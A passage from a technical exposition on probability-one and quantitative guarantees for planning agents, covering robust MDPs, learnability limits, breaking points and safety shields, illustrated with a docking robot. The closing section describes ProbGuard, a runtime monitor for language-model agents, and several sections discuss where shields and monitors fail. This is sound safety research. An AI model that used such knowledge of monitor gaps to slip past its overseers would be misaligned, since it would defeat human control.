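Values below 1 do change when the model's probabilities are wrong. With the risky door, which opens with probability 0.2 and drops the robot with probability 0.01, the best policy docks with probability 0.952. If that door really opens with probability 0.02, "always door" docks with probability only 0.02/0.03, or 0.667, and the robot should take the ramp instead. The qualitative answer is "no" in both cases, so the error doesn't affect it, but the designers can't use it to discover that they have chosen the wrong route.

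Chatterjee (2011) proved in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* that the value changes continuously as long as every support stays the same. The proof uses Freidlin and Wentzell's formula, which expresses the probability of reaching a goal in a Markov chain as a fraction. If the chain has $N$ states in which the outcome is still open, the numerator and denominator are sums of products of $N$ transition probabilities, with no minus signs. If each transition probability is off by at most a factor of $1+r$, the numerator and denominator therefore change by at most a factor of $(1+r)^N$ each, and the result by at most $(1+r)^{2N}$.

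For the risky door, $N = 1$, so errors of 10% change the result by at most 21%. For $N = 100$, the bound for the same errors is a factor of about 190 million, which is too large to limit the result at all. Keeping the result within 10% would require errors below about 0.05%. This is a worst case, and most models are far less sensitive. The formula also shows that relative errors matter more than absolute ones. An absolute error of 0.01 hardly affects the door's chance of opening, but it can double the risk of a fall, which lowers the probability of docking from 0.952 to 0.909.

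Chatterjee also proved that a memoryless policy that is optimal in the estimated model is close to optimal in the real system, provided the errors are small enough and the model is right about which transitions are possible. Chatterjee argues that this last condition is realistic, since designers usually know which variables an action can change and have to estimate only how often it does so. The proof covers MDPs and games in which two players take turns. Solan proved in 2003 that the values of two-player stochastic games in general converge if impossible transitions stay impossible. But *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) lists as an open question whether a player can choose a near-optimal strategy that stays near-optimal in all nearby games.

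### An overlooked outcome

Now suppose the designers missed something, and each attempt at the harmless door carries a risk $\varepsilon$ of a fall. As with the one-in-a-billion risk considered earlier, the qualitative answer is "no" for every $\varepsilon$ above zero, while the value hardly moves. "Always door" docks with probability

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+\varepsilon},$$

which is 0.999995 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$.

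The value is this stable only because the task is short. Suppose a policy takes $T$ steps on average in the designers' model, and each step departs from that model with probability at most $\varepsilon$. A run can depart at step $k$ only if it is still going then, so summing over all steps gives a failure probability of at most $\varepsilon T$. For the door this is $5\varepsilon$. If $T$ is large, the bound is useless, and the true probability of success can be tiny. In the designers' model, each task in the table has the qualitative answer "yes" and the value 1.

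| Task | Average number of steps in the model | Probability of success with an overlooked risk of $10^{-6}$ per step |
|---|---|---|
| dock through a door that opens with probability 0.2 | 5 | 0.999995 |
| dock through a door that opens with probability 0.02 | 50 | 0.99995 |
| toss 30 heads in a row | 2.1 billion | 0.0005 |
| dock again and again forever | no end | 0 |

In the last row the robot leaves the dock after each arrival and tries the door again. For any $\varepsilon > 0$ it almost surely falls eventually, so the value is 0, whereas at $\varepsilon = 0$ it is 1. Chatterjee gives a family of Markov chains with the same behaviour, in which the error in the transition probabilities shrinks to zero while the error in the value stays at 1. The condition on the supports is therefore necessary for quantitative answers too.

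A query with a time limit is more useful for this robot, as it is for the one on patrol. The overlooked risk lowers the probability of docking every day for a year by only about 0.002.

A reachability value can also jump if the model includes an outcome that cannot happen. Suppose there is no ramp, and the designers believe the door opens once in a million attempts when it is actually bricked up. Their estimate of that probability is off by only one in a million, but the true reachability value is 0, while their model gives 1.

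### What trials can show

A single observation proves that an outcome is possible, but no number of trials proves that one is impossible. If each attempt causes a fall with probability $p$, then $n$ attempts in a row pass without a fall with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability has dropped to 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

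After a thousand attempts without a fall, the bound is 0.003. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million such attempts, and it never reaches zero.

A "yes" to the qualitative question depends on claims that something can happen, such as the door opening, and claims that something cannot, such as a fall caused by trying the door. Trials can establish only the first type. A "no" has a similar weakness, because it treats the foot of the stairs as a dead end and so assumes that nobody ever carries the robot back up. Evidence that something is impossible has to come from outside the trials, for instance from knowing that a wall separates the door from the stairs. Some tools instead treat nothing as impossible, as the runtime monitor ProbGuard does when it gives unseen transitions a small positive probability.

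Trials do support a quantitative guarantee. Suppose the door opened in 200 of 1,000 attempts and the robot never fell. We can then be 97.5% confident that an attempt opens the door with probability at least 0.175, and 97.5% confident that it causes a fall with probability at most 0.0037. Both bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence, and if they do, "always door" docks with probability at least 0.175/(0.175 + 0.0037), or about 0.98. More trials can bring both the guaranteed probability of docking and the confidence level closer to one. The guarantee assumes that the attempts were independent and that the door will keep behaving as it did during the trials.

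### Why no learner can guarantee an infinite-horizon goal

In that calculation, the designers had already chosen the policy to test. Finding a good policy by trial and error is harder. Learning theorists usually ask for a policy that is *probably approximately correct* (PAC). For any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ and any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the algorithm must return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose probability of success is within $\varepsilon$ of the value. The number of transitions it samples may grow only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, the number of states and the number of actions.

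Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable in every MDP exactly when it is *finitary*. A formula is finitary if there is a fixed number of steps $H$ after which every run has definitely succeeded or definitely failed. "Dock within 50 steps" is finitary, while "eventually dock" and "never touch the stairs" are not.

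The proof uses pairs of MDPs that a learner cannot tell apart in time. For example, suppose two buildings each have a hall with a red door and a green door, and each door opens with probability $p$ per attempt. In one building, the red door leads to the dock and the green door to the stairs, while in the other the destinations are swapped. A robot that knew which building it was in could dock with probability one in either.

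The robot learns which building it is in only when a door opens. With probability $(1-p)^N$, none of its first $N$ attempts opens a door. It then has to settle on a policy without any relevant information. A policy that docks with probability $x$ in one building goes down the stairs with probability $x$ in the other, so no policy does better than one half in both. In at least one of the buildings, the learner therefore picks a bad policy at least half of the time when it has seen nothing. To keep the overall chance of a bad policy at or below $\delta$, it needs $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^N \leq \delta$, or

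$$N \geq \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$ this means 11 attempts if $p = 0.2$, 2,302 if $p = 0.001$ and about 2.3 million if $p = 10^{-6}$. Because $p$ is unknown, no number of attempts fixed in advance is enough for every building. A simulator that lets the learner try any action in any state doesn't help, because the theorem covers that case too.

A deadline removes the problem. If the robot must dock within 50 steps, the choice of door changes its probability of success by at most $50p$. For $p \leq 0.002$ this is within a tolerance of 0.1, so either door will do. For larger $p$, 1,151 attempts keep the chance of a bad policy below 0.05, so the same number of attempts works for every $p$. For finitary formulas in general, Yang and colleagues reduce the problem to maximising reward over a fixed number of steps, for which PAC algorithms already existed.

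Yang and colleagues extend the negative result to every other formula that is not finitary. They prove that each such formula has either a run that succeeds but could at every moment still turn into a failure, or a run that fails but could at every moment still turn into a success. Staying in the hall forever is a run of the first type for "never touch the stairs" and of the second type for "eventually dock". They then label the states of the two buildings so that satisfying the formula is the same as getting through the right door.

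They also ran several published reinforcement learning algorithms on a pair of this kind, with $p$ ranging from 0.1 down to 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as $p$ fell. The difficulty therefore affects real algorithms, at least in environments built to expose it.

The theorem means that the learner can promise neither a policy that docks almost surely nor one that comes within 0.1 of the value. But it concerns the hardest environments. In a building where doors open one time in five, a few dozen attempts will almost certainly be enough, though a learner that has not yet seen a door open cannot tell whether it is in such a building.

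### Assumptions that make learning possible

The most direct way around the theorem is to assume a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on all nonzero transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and others that gives PAC guarantees under this assumption. In the two buildings, $p$ then cannot be arbitrarily small, so a fixed number of attempts is enough.

The same assumption that lets designers detect a trap by simulation also lets them establish a support from trials. If $p_{\min} = 0.01$, they can delete the fall from the model with 95% confidence after 299 attempts without a fall, because $0.99^{299}$ is below 0.05. The deletion algorithm's answer then also has 95% confidence. In larger models, the designers have to test each state-action pair separately and divide the permitted chance of error among the pairs.

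However, trials cannot confirm $p_{\min}$ itself. Setting it to 0.01 assumes that a one-in-a-billion fall cannot happen, and setting it to $10^{-6}$ raises the number of attempts needed to about three million. The bound follows from the design of a coin or a randomised protocol, but it has to be guessed for a worn lock or a person in the corridor.

Other approaches weaken the promise. The guarantee of Fu and Topcu's 2014 algorithm depends on how long the MDP takes to settle into a steady state, which the designers have to know. The learner in Ashok and colleagues (2019) runs for a fixed time, then returns a policy and the best error bound it has reached, which may be 1 and therefore uninformative. Other methods replace the LTL formula with a relaxed version that has an adjustable parameter and approaches the original as the parameter approaches a limit. Yang and colleagues conjecture that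 such versions are learnable for any fixed parameter value, but their objectives differ from the original, just as a discounted reward for docking differs from the probability of docking.

### Planning for a range of models

Designers can plan for every model consistent with the data instead of trusting one estimate. *Correct-by-construction reach-avoid control of partially observable linear stochastic systems* (2021) defines an interval MDP, which gives each transition an interval of probabilities. The more general robust MDP assigns a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of permitted distributions to each state $s$ and action $a$. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) surveys the theory and its applications.

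The worst case is a game. The agent follows a policy $\sigma$, and an imaginary opponent, usually called nature or the environment, follows a policy $\rho$ that picks a permitted distribution after seeing each of the agent's actions. The robust value is what the agent can secure against every such opponent:

$$\text{Val}_s(\Phi) = \sup_{\sigma}\,\inf_{\rho}\,\Pr^{\sigma,\rho}_{s}(\Phi).$$

For reachability, the robust values satisfy the optimality equations with one extra minimisation:

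$$x_s = \max_a \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_t P(t)\,x_t.$$

Suppose each attempt at the door opens it with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 and causes a fall with a probability between 0 and 0.01. The worst case is 0.1 and 0.01, which gives $x_{\text{hall}} = 0.1 + 0.89\,x_{\text{hall}}$ and a robust value of 0.909. The table compares this case with two others. The ramp keeps its exact probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in all three cases.

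| What the designers know about each attempt at the door | Can the robot dock almost surely in the worst case? | Robust value |
|---|---|---|
| opens with probability 0.1 to 0.3, never causes a fall | yes | 1 |
| opens with probability 0.1 to 0.3, causes a fall with probability 0 to 0.01 | no | 0.909 |
| opens with probability 0 to 0.3, never causes a fall | no | 0.9 |

In the first row, uncertainty about the exact numbers does not change the qualitative answer. In the other two rows, an interval includes zero, so the support itself is uncertain. The designers cannot rule out a fall in the second row or a locked door in the third. Intervals estimated from trials look like the second row, because the upper bound on the probability of a fall is never zero, even if nobody has seen one.

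### Deciding probability one without exact probabilities

*Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) extends the deletion algorithm to robust MDPs. A set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ usually contains infinitely many distributions, so the algorithm cannot check them one by one. It instead uses two oracles, subroutines that answer yes-or-no questions about a state $s$ and a set of states $B$.

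- The agent's oracle determines whether some action gives a positive chance of entering $B$ in the next step under every permitted distribution.
- The environment's oracle determines whether every action has some permitted distribution with a positive chance of entering $B$.

The algorithm then works in rounds.

1. Search backwards from the goal with the agent's oracle. This finds every state from which the agent can force a positive chance of reaching the goal.
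2. Take the states that the search missed. Search backwards from them with the environment's oracle, which adds the states from which nature can force a positive chance of entering that set.
3. Delete all the states found in step 2, and every action that might lead to one of them. Repeat until step 1 misses nothing.

In the third row of the table, the algorithm deletes the foot of the stairs and the action "ramp" in the first round. In the second round, the door is the only action left in the hall. Nature may set the door's chance of opening to zero, so the search from the dock does not reach the hall, and the algorithm deletes the hall.

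The proof of correctness uses a version of the lemma from the earlier proofs. If a memoryless policy guarantees a success probability of at least some $m > 0$ from every state, it guarantees probability 1 from every state. For this step, Asadi and colleagues assume that the sets of distributions are compact, which for intervals means that they include their endpoints. Then, if every permitted distribution gives some chance of progress, there is a smallest such chance, and nature cannot push it towards zero over repeated attempts. They prove that under this assumption limit-sure and almost-sure success coincide for both reachability and parity objectives.

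With $N$ states, the algorithm needs at most order $N^3$ oracle calls. Uncertainty sets often contain all distributions within a certain distance of an estimate. When that distance is an $L_p$ norm, as is usual, each call takes linear time, so the total time is of order $N^4$. An earlier method translated the robust MDP into an ordinary two-player game, which can be exponentially larger than the MDP.

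Asadi and colleagues tested a prototype on slippery-ice grids of up to 80 × 80 squares and on standard benchmark models with up to 10,000 states, with a limit of one minute per instance. It solved 426 of 432 reachability instances, while the earlier method solved 81. Of those 426, 143 used round sets, based on the $L_2$ norm, that the earlier method cannot handle. On the remaining 288 instances, the prototype solved 283 and the earlier method 81. Where both succeeded, the prototype took about 0.1 seconds and the earlier method more than 6. Part of the gain comes from solving an easier problem, since the earlier method also computes the long-run average reward.

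For parity objectives, the simpler of two algorithms solved all 135 instances, although its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of priorities. The other has a better theoretical bound but solved only 120. Asadi and colleagues chose the sizes of the uncertainty sets on the ice at random, so these tests measure speed, not how often a "yes" answer would still hold under a realistic amount of uncertainty.

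### Probabilities that may shrink

Sometimes designers know that an outcome is possible but don't know a positive lower bound on its probability. They can express this with an open interval, which excludes its endpoints. For example, *Qualitative Reachability for Open Interval Markov Chains* (Sproston, 2018) studies a state from which the system moves to the goal with a probability known only to be strictly between 0 and 1.

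If the door's chance of opening is unknown but fixed, a robot that keeps trying will dock with probability one. If the chance may change with each attempt, it can shrink so quickly that the robot may never dock, as in the earlier example with chances of 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on. The probability of docking stays above zero, but it can be arbitrarily close to zero if the first chance is small enough.

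This limits the argument that qualitative answers are robust. Both outcomes remain possible at every attempt, so the support never changes, yet the probability-one guarantee fails. The argument holds if both the supports are right and the nonzero probabilities stay above some fixed positive level. An ordinary MDP has such a level because its probabilities are constant.

An open interval can also rule out probability one. If the risk of a fall is above 0 and below 0.01, in some permitted models the robot docks with a probability as close to one as we like, but in none does it dock almost surely. A common shortcut replaces each open interval with the closed interval that has the same endpoints. This changes probabilities by arbitrarily little but gives the wrong qualitative answer, because it adds a model in which the risk is zero and the robot docks almost surely.

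Sproston gives exact polynomial-time algorithms for systems without an agent's choices. They avoid listing the supports, since a state with $k$ outgoing transitions can have up to $2^k - 1$ of them. They also need a little arithmetic, such as checking whether the upper ends of several intervals add up to at least 1. Three of the four basic questions have the same answer whether the probabilities are fixed or may change. The exception is whether the system reaches the goal with probability one under *every* permitted choice of probabilities. For that question, the algorithm looks for a set of states outside the goal that the system can stay in with a probability arbitrarily close to one at each step. If the system can reach such a set, the answer is "no".

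### Outcomes that have no probabilities

For some events, even a probability interval is hard to justify. A robot's wheels slip at a measurable rate, but a person working next to it may act for reasons that no statistics capture. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, combine both types of uncertainty in a model that assigns probabilities to sets of states but places no restriction on which state within the resulting set occurs.

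In their example, a robot moves across a map of hexagons and knows which hexagon it is in, but not its exact position there. When it drives forward, it ends up with probability 0.8 in one of two hexagons ahead, depending on that position, and with probability 0.1 in each of two others. If the values of the two hexagons ahead are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and those of the others are $x_3$ and $x_4$, the value of driving forward is

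$$0.8 \min(x_1, x_2) + 0.1\,x_3 + 0.1\,x_4.$$

The usual method of handling temporal logic with end components fails in this model because nature may forever avoid a state that the graph shows as reachable. Yu and colleagues therefore compute a winning region directly. They start with all the accepting states that the robot can reach and calculate the robust probability of returning to an accepting state from each. They delete every accepting state where this probability is below 1, then repeat the calculation with the remaining states until there are none to delete. The planner then maximises the worst-case probability of reaching the region.

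In the case study, a robot has to visit three groups of base stations again and again while avoiding obstacles. On a map of 10 × 5 hexagons, the model has 800 states, of which 509 belong to the winning region. The robust value from the starting position is 0.85, and the whole calculation took about ten seconds. In 1,000 simulated runs of 2,000 steps each, the robot succeeded 868 times. This agrees with the calculated value but is a weak test of it, since no finite run can confirm success at a task that never ends, and the simulation made nature's choices at random instead of picking the worst ones.

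A more serious concern is that the program could miss a very small risk, because it finds the winning region by value iteration and stops when no value changes by more than 0.001. The oracle-based algorithm avoids this problem, and it applies here because the permitted distributions for each action form a compact set described by linear inequalities.

### Counting the disturbances that break a policy

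Robust planning protects against errors of a known size. Designers may also want to know how much interference a policy can take before it fails. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a policy's *breaking point*, the smallest number of disturbances that makes the policy miss its requirement. A disturbance replaces the agent's chosen action with another, as when a gust of wind pushes a drone sideways. One example compares two drone paths, one close to some trees and one farther away, that a qualitative analysis without disturbances cannot tell apart. After a disturbance, the drone on the farther path still reaches its target with probability one, while the drone on the closer path can crash.

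The worst-case breaking point is the smallest $k$ such that an adversary can break the policy without ever using more than $k$ disturbances in a run. The expected breaking point is the smallest average number of disturbances per run that can break the policy when the adversary may act at random. In the worked example of Grover and colleagues, the policy has to reach its goal with probability above 0.4. One disturbance isn't enough to break this requirement but two are, so the worst-case breaking point is 2. The expected breaking point is 1.1, because the adversary can always disturb the first decision and then disturb the next one with probability 0.2 if the run reaches it.

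If a disturbance pushes the robot at the harmless door onto the ramp once, its probability of docking under "always door" falls from 1 to 0.9.

| Requirement | Worst-case breaking point | Expected breaking point |
|---|---|---|
| dock with probability one | 1 | 0 |
| dock with probability above 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 |
| dock with probability above 0.85 | no number of pushes is enough | no number of pushes is enough |

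The 0.5 is the value at which an adversary who pushes the robot half the time lowers the probability of docking to exactly 0.95. The zero in the first row means that even an arbitrarily rare push breaks a requirement of probability one. The adversary cannot break the last requirement, because the robot can take the ramp only once.

The result depends on what a disturbance can do. If it can only hold the door shut for one step, the robot still docks with probability one despite any finite number of disturbances. For such cases, Grover and colleagues measure how frequent the disturbances must be to break the guarantee. Here the adversary would have to hold the door shut at practically every step, so the worst-case frequency is 1.

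Calculating a breaking point doesn't require an estimate of how likely disturbances are, so it is useful for faults and interference that nobody can predict. Designers still have to list the possible disturbances, and the calculation assumes the rest of the model is correct. Grover and colleagues give algorithms and proofs but no experiments. For a fixed memoryless policy, a program can find the expected breaking point in polynomial time, while finding the worst-case breaking point is in PSPACE, a class that probably contains much harder problems. A policy with the highest possible worst-case breaking point may need memory, because the best action can depend on how many disturbances have already occurred.

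## Can one agent be given both kinds of guarantee?

Several policies may dock the robot with probability one but differ in speed, energy use and other properties that qualitative analysis does not cover. Designers can therefore require this guarantee and use quantitative analysis to choose among the policies that meet it.

### Optimising inside the winning region

The simplest method first uses the deletion algorithm to find the winning region and remove every action that may lead out of it. A program then minimises cost or time in the remaining model.

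Suppose the hall also has a heavy door, which opens half the time but takes three units of energy per attempt. An attempt at the first door takes one unit, and so does the ramp.

| Policy | Probability of docking | Average number of moves | Average energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| always first door | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| always heavy door | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| ramp at once | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The first step removes the ramp. The second step picks the first door if the designers want to save energy and the heavy door if they want to save time. The guarantee requires at least four more units of energy or one more move than taking the ramp.

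The second step can go wrong if some actions use no energy. If the robot can wait in the hall without using energy, it uses the least energy by waiting forever. Waiting never leads out of the winning region, so the first step doesn't remove it. The program has to minimise over the policies that dock almost surely, not over all policies that stay in the region. Assigning a positive energy use to every action, including waiting, has the same effect, because a policy that may never dock then has an infinite expected energy use.

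For tasks that never end, the best policy may need unlimited memory. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends working in the hall but must dock infinitely often. If it works for $k$ steps before its $k$-th return to the dock, its average reward per step tends to 1, the maximum. A robot with finite memory can get arbitrarily close to this average but can't reach it, because it spends a fixed share of its time docking.

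### One requirement surely, another with high probability

Some requirements call for more than probability one. Suppose the hall has a charging mat that always works but charges slowly, and a robot that uses it stays there for the night. The designers want the robot to surely reach a charger, either the mat or the dock, and to reach the dock with the highest possible probability.

Each requirement is easy to meet alone. Going straight to the mat charges the robot surely, and "always door" reaches the dock almost surely. No policy does both, because a robot that docks with probability one must keep trying the door until it succeeds, and on the run where every try fails, it never charges. But a robot that tries the door up to $n$ times, then goes to the mat if they all fail, charges surely and reaches the dock with probability $1 - 0.8^n$, which is 0.991 for 21 tries and 0.999 for 31.

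The combination is therefore possible limit-surely but not almost surely, although in a finite MDP the two grades coincide for each requirement on its own. Gaba found the same gap for window objectives, which rule out long stretches of low payoff. The gap depends on the robot being unable to leave the mat. If it could leave, it could charge first and then try the door for as long as necessary.

Research on such combinations goes back to Bruyère and colleagues, who introduced *beyond worst-case synthesis*, which treats the environment as an adversary for one requirement and as random for the other. Berthon and colleagues applied the idea to pairs of parity objectives, where the policy must meet the first surely and the second almost surely or with a given probability. They point out that this is harder than combining two averages. An agent can later make up payoff it lost while following a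 cautious policy, but it can't make up for violating a parity objective infinitely often, whatever it does in between.

They proved that the problem is in NP ∩ coNP, meaning that both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. The problem is at least as hard as solving a parity game, which is what the agent must do to meet the first requirement alone. The agent needs only finite memory if the second requirement is to reach a goal with a given probability. If the second requirement is also a parity objective, the agent may need infinite memory, as in the earlier example of a robot that calls for help less and less often. *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (2024) extends the setting to several goals, each with its own threshold.

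### The best average under a guarantee

Gaba and Guha (2025), in *Optimising Expectation with Guarantees for Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, maximise an expected payoff subject to a guarantee. They use windows because an ordinary average can hide long gaps. A power plant that has to deliver 10 megawatts on average could deliver 240 for one hour and nothing for the rest of the day. With a one-hour window, it has to average 10 megawatts every hour. The payoff of a run is the highest average that the agent reaches within every window from some point on.

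When the guarantee must hold surely, the algorithm first deletes the states from which the agent cannot secure the guaranteed payoff against an adversary. It then calculates the highest payoff the agent could secure from each remaining state. Finally, it solves an ordinary optimisation problem in which the agent decides where to stop and collect that payoff.

The agent may be able to approach the best expected payoff without ever reaching it. In one of their examples, the agent can secure a payoff of 2 in one part of the model and 0 in another, and each attempt to reach the better part may fail. By making enough attempts before settling for 0, the agent can bring its expected payoff as close to 2 as it likes, but never to exactly 2, because it has to stop trying at some point to keep its sure guarantee. The robot with the mat faces the same problem.

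If the guarantee only has to hold with probability $p$, deleting states in this way would be a mistake, since the agent may accept failure on some runs to do better on others. Gaba and Guha describe a choice between a safe region that pays 1 and a gamble that pays −1 with probability 0.6 and 9 with probability 0.4. The agent must avoid a loss with probability at least 0.5 and earn at least 2 on average. The safe region earns too little, and the gamble, which earns 3 on average, avoids a loss too rarely. An agent that picks the safe region with probability $q$ meets both conditions if

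$$q + 0.4\,(1-q) \geq 0.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad q + 3\,(1-q) \geq 2,$$

that is, if $q$ is between 1/6 and 1/2. The paper gives 1/3 as the upper limit, which would be correct if the safe region paid 0. Either way, the agent has to randomise.

The table lists the main results for windows of a fixed maximum length. "Polynomial" means polynomial in the size of the model and in the length of the window.

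| Guarantee | Further aim | Time | Policies that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| a payoff surely | highest expected payoff | polynomial | finite memory, arbitrarily close to the best |
| a payoff almost surely | highest expected payoff | polynomial | finite memory |
| a payoff with probability $p$ | a given expected payoff | polynomial | finite memory and randomisation |
| a payoff surely | a higher payoff almost surely | polynomial | finite memory |
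| a payoff surely | a higher payoff limit-surely | polynomial | finite memory, growing with the required closeness |

If the window can have any length as long as it stays bounded, all five problems lie in NP ∩ coNP. In each case the combined problem is in the same class as its parts, but combining guarantees can require more memory. With windows of any bounded length, an agent needs no memory to secure a single payoff, either surely or almost surely. Gaba proved that an agent that has to secure one payoff surely and a higher one almost surely may need memory proportional to the number of states times the largest payoff in the model. In the limit-sure case, the bound on memory also grows exponentially with the number of states, because the agent has to count its attempts and a successful attempt may be very rare.

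### Shields that permit no risk

All these methods produce a finished policy. A designer may instead want to let a learning program or an unverified planner choose the actions, and only prevent it from breaking the guarantee. A shield does this by checking each action against the winning region. In the dock example, it blocks "ramp" and permits "door". If the robot can't see its full situation, the shield tracks the belief support and permits an action only if every belief support that could result is in the winning region.

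Junges and colleagues note that such a shield needs only the graph of possible transitions, not their probabilities or the agent's rewards. Designers can therefore install it before the agent has learned anything. However, the shield depends on the graph being accurate, and trials cannot show that the graph includes every dangerous outcome.

If the robot can wait, the shield lets it wait forever and never dock. Junges and colleagues address this by requiring the policy to be fair, which means that in every belief support that occurs infinitely often, it takes every permitted action infinitely often. They state that every fair policy that obeys the shield reaches the goal almost surely. An agent that only has to avoid bad states doesn't need the fairness condition.

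When the agent can observe its state, the condition works because an action repeated forever almost surely produces each of its possible outcomes, as explained for end components.

Under partial observation the condition is slightly too weak. Suppose one of two identical doors leads to the dock and the other to an empty cupboard, and somebody moves the dock to a random side whenever the robot opens the cupboard. Nothing here is dangerous, so the shield permits every action. As before, each report about where the charger hums is right with probability 0.85. A robot could listen until one side leads by $n$ reports and then open the *other* door, with $n$ equal to 1 the first time, 2 the second time and so on. Unless it docks, it almost surely listens and opens both doors infinitely often, so it is fair, but the probability that it ever docks is at most 0.19. Junges and colleagues only sketch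 their proof, and the sketch relies on a property of finite Markov chains that doesn't apply here because this robot has infinite memory. Requiring every permitted action to have at least some fixed positive probability at every step is enough to fix this, because the lemma from the probability-one proofs then applies.

Fair policies can still be slow. A robot that tries the door with probability 0.01 at each step and otherwise waits is fair, but it takes an average of 500 steps to dock.

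### Experiments with shields under partial observation

Junges and colleagues let shielded agents move at random through grid problems. The agents never entered a bad state and reached their goals, though only after many steps. Larger winning regions gave the agents more freedom to move.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) combines these shields with POMCP, a widely used planner that chooses each action by simulating thousands of possible futures. The paper compares a version in which the shield checks only the action the robot is about to take with one in which it also blocks unsafe actions within the simulated futures. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs, with shields calculated separately for each part of the map.

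| Problem | States | Unsafe visits per run without a shield | Reward without a shield | Shield on the next action only | Shield in the simulations too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoiding obstacles | 82 | 1.9 | 974 | 939 | 964 |
| refuelling on the way | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199 | −248 | 934 |
| sampling rocks | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 1,008 | −119 | 540 |

The shielded robots made no unsafe visits in any run. Their rewards depended on whether the shield restricted only the robot's next action or also the actions in the planner's simulations. When it restricted only the next action, the planner evaluated that action by simulating futures that included actions the shield would later forbid. When the shield also restricted the simulations, the robot sometimes earned more than it did without a shield, because it avoided mistakes that reduced its reward. In the largest problem, it earned about half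 as much as it did without a shield.

Calculating one shield for the whole map did not succeed within the one-hour limit on three of the nine problems, while the separate shields worked on all nine. But the separate shields can be stricter than necessary. In one example, the only safe route out of a room leads back through the previous room, and the separate method does not find it.

The guarantee can fail because POMCP stores only a sample of the states the robot may be in. If the sample misses a state, the shield may permit an action that is dangerous there. Sheng and colleagues use a large sample, which makes this error unlikely but still possible.

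### Shields that permit some risk

With the risky door, which drops the robot down the stairs once in a hundred attempts, a qualitative shield blocks every action in the hall. A threshold shield can still help. It permits an action if the agent could then succeed with probability at least $\lambda$ by acting optimally from there on:

$$\sum_t \delta(s,a)(t)\,\text{Val}_t(\Phi) \geq \lambda.$$

This probability is 0.952 for the door and 0.9 for the ramp. A threshold of 0.95 therefore permits the door and blocks the ramp, while 0.9 permits both.

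A threshold shield guarantees less than $\lambda$ suggests, because the agent need not act optimally after a permitted action. Suppose a robot's route has two shortcuts, each with a 0.05 risk of a fall, and is otherwise safe. With $\lambda = 0.94$, the shield permits the first shortcut, since the robot could skip the second and succeed with probability 0.95. If the robot survives, its past risk no longer counts, so the shield also permits the second. A robot that takes both shortcuts succeeds with probability only 0.9025.

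Small risks add up over time. If a shield permits a 0.001 risk at every step, the robot's probability of surviving 1,000 steps can be as low as 0.368. A qualitative shield avoids this problem because it permits no risk at any step.

This explains why, as Junges and colleagues remark, a largest winning region exists for probability-one reachability but not for reachability with a threshold. Either shortcut is acceptable if the robot skips the other, so no fixed list of permitted actions allows exactly the acceptable behavior. A list with both shortcuts lets the robot take both, and a list with only one rules out a shortcut that would be acceptable on its own.

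One solution is to give the agent a risk budget $r$ and make the shield keep account of it. Before each action, the shield divides the budget among the possible next states. It permits action $a$ if it can find budgets $r_t$ such that

$$\sum_t \delta(s,a)(t)\,r_t \leq r,$$

where $r_t$ must be at least the lowest risk the agent can achieve from state $t$. At the foot of the stairs that risk is 1. The expected budget never rises, and a fall requires a budget of 1, so the total probability of a fall is at most the initial budget.

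Suppose the door is harmless again and the budget is 0.08. The shield blocks the ramp at first, because the ramp needs a budget of 0.1. If the robot tries the door, it needs no budget on the runs where the door opens. The door stays shut with probability 0.8, so the shield can assign 0.08/0.8 = 0.1 to those runs. After one failed attempt, the robot may take the ramp. Its overall risk is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, which equals the initial budget.

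### A monitor for agents built on language models

The shields described so far need a model of the agent's environment, which designers rarely have for an agent that runs on a large language model (LLM). Such an agent reads instructions in ordinary language and decides which tools to use or what to do next. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that learns a model from the agent's past behaviour.

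1. Experts choose a few yes-or-no properties that matter for safety. For a household robot these could be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for too long. Each combination of answers is one abstract state, and the experts rule out impossible states and transitions.
2. The program records runs of the agent and counts how often it moves from each abstract state to each other one.
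3. It turns the counts into a Markov chain. If the agent was in state $i$ a total of $n_i$ times and moved from there to state $j$ a total of $n_{ij}$ times, the estimated probability of that transition is
$$\frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i},$$
where $k_i$ is the number of transitions from state $i$ that the experts consider possible.
4. While the agent runs, the model checker PRISM calculates the probability that it will stay safe from its current state. If this is below a threshold $\theta$, the monitor intervenes.

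Adding 1 in the formula is a standard technique called Laplace smoothing. Suppose the agent has been in a state 184 times, four transitions are possible from there, and one of them has never occurred. Plain counting gives that transition probability zero, while smoothing gives it 1/188, or about 0.005. With smoothing, the experts' list alone determines the model's support, and the recorded runs determine only the probabilities.

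The chain contains no choices because it describes what the agent usually does. ProbGuard therefore estimates how safe the agent's usual behavior is, whereas a threshold shield calculates how safe the agent could be if it took the safest actions from now on. So a ProbGuard alarm doesn't mean the agent has no safe way to continue.

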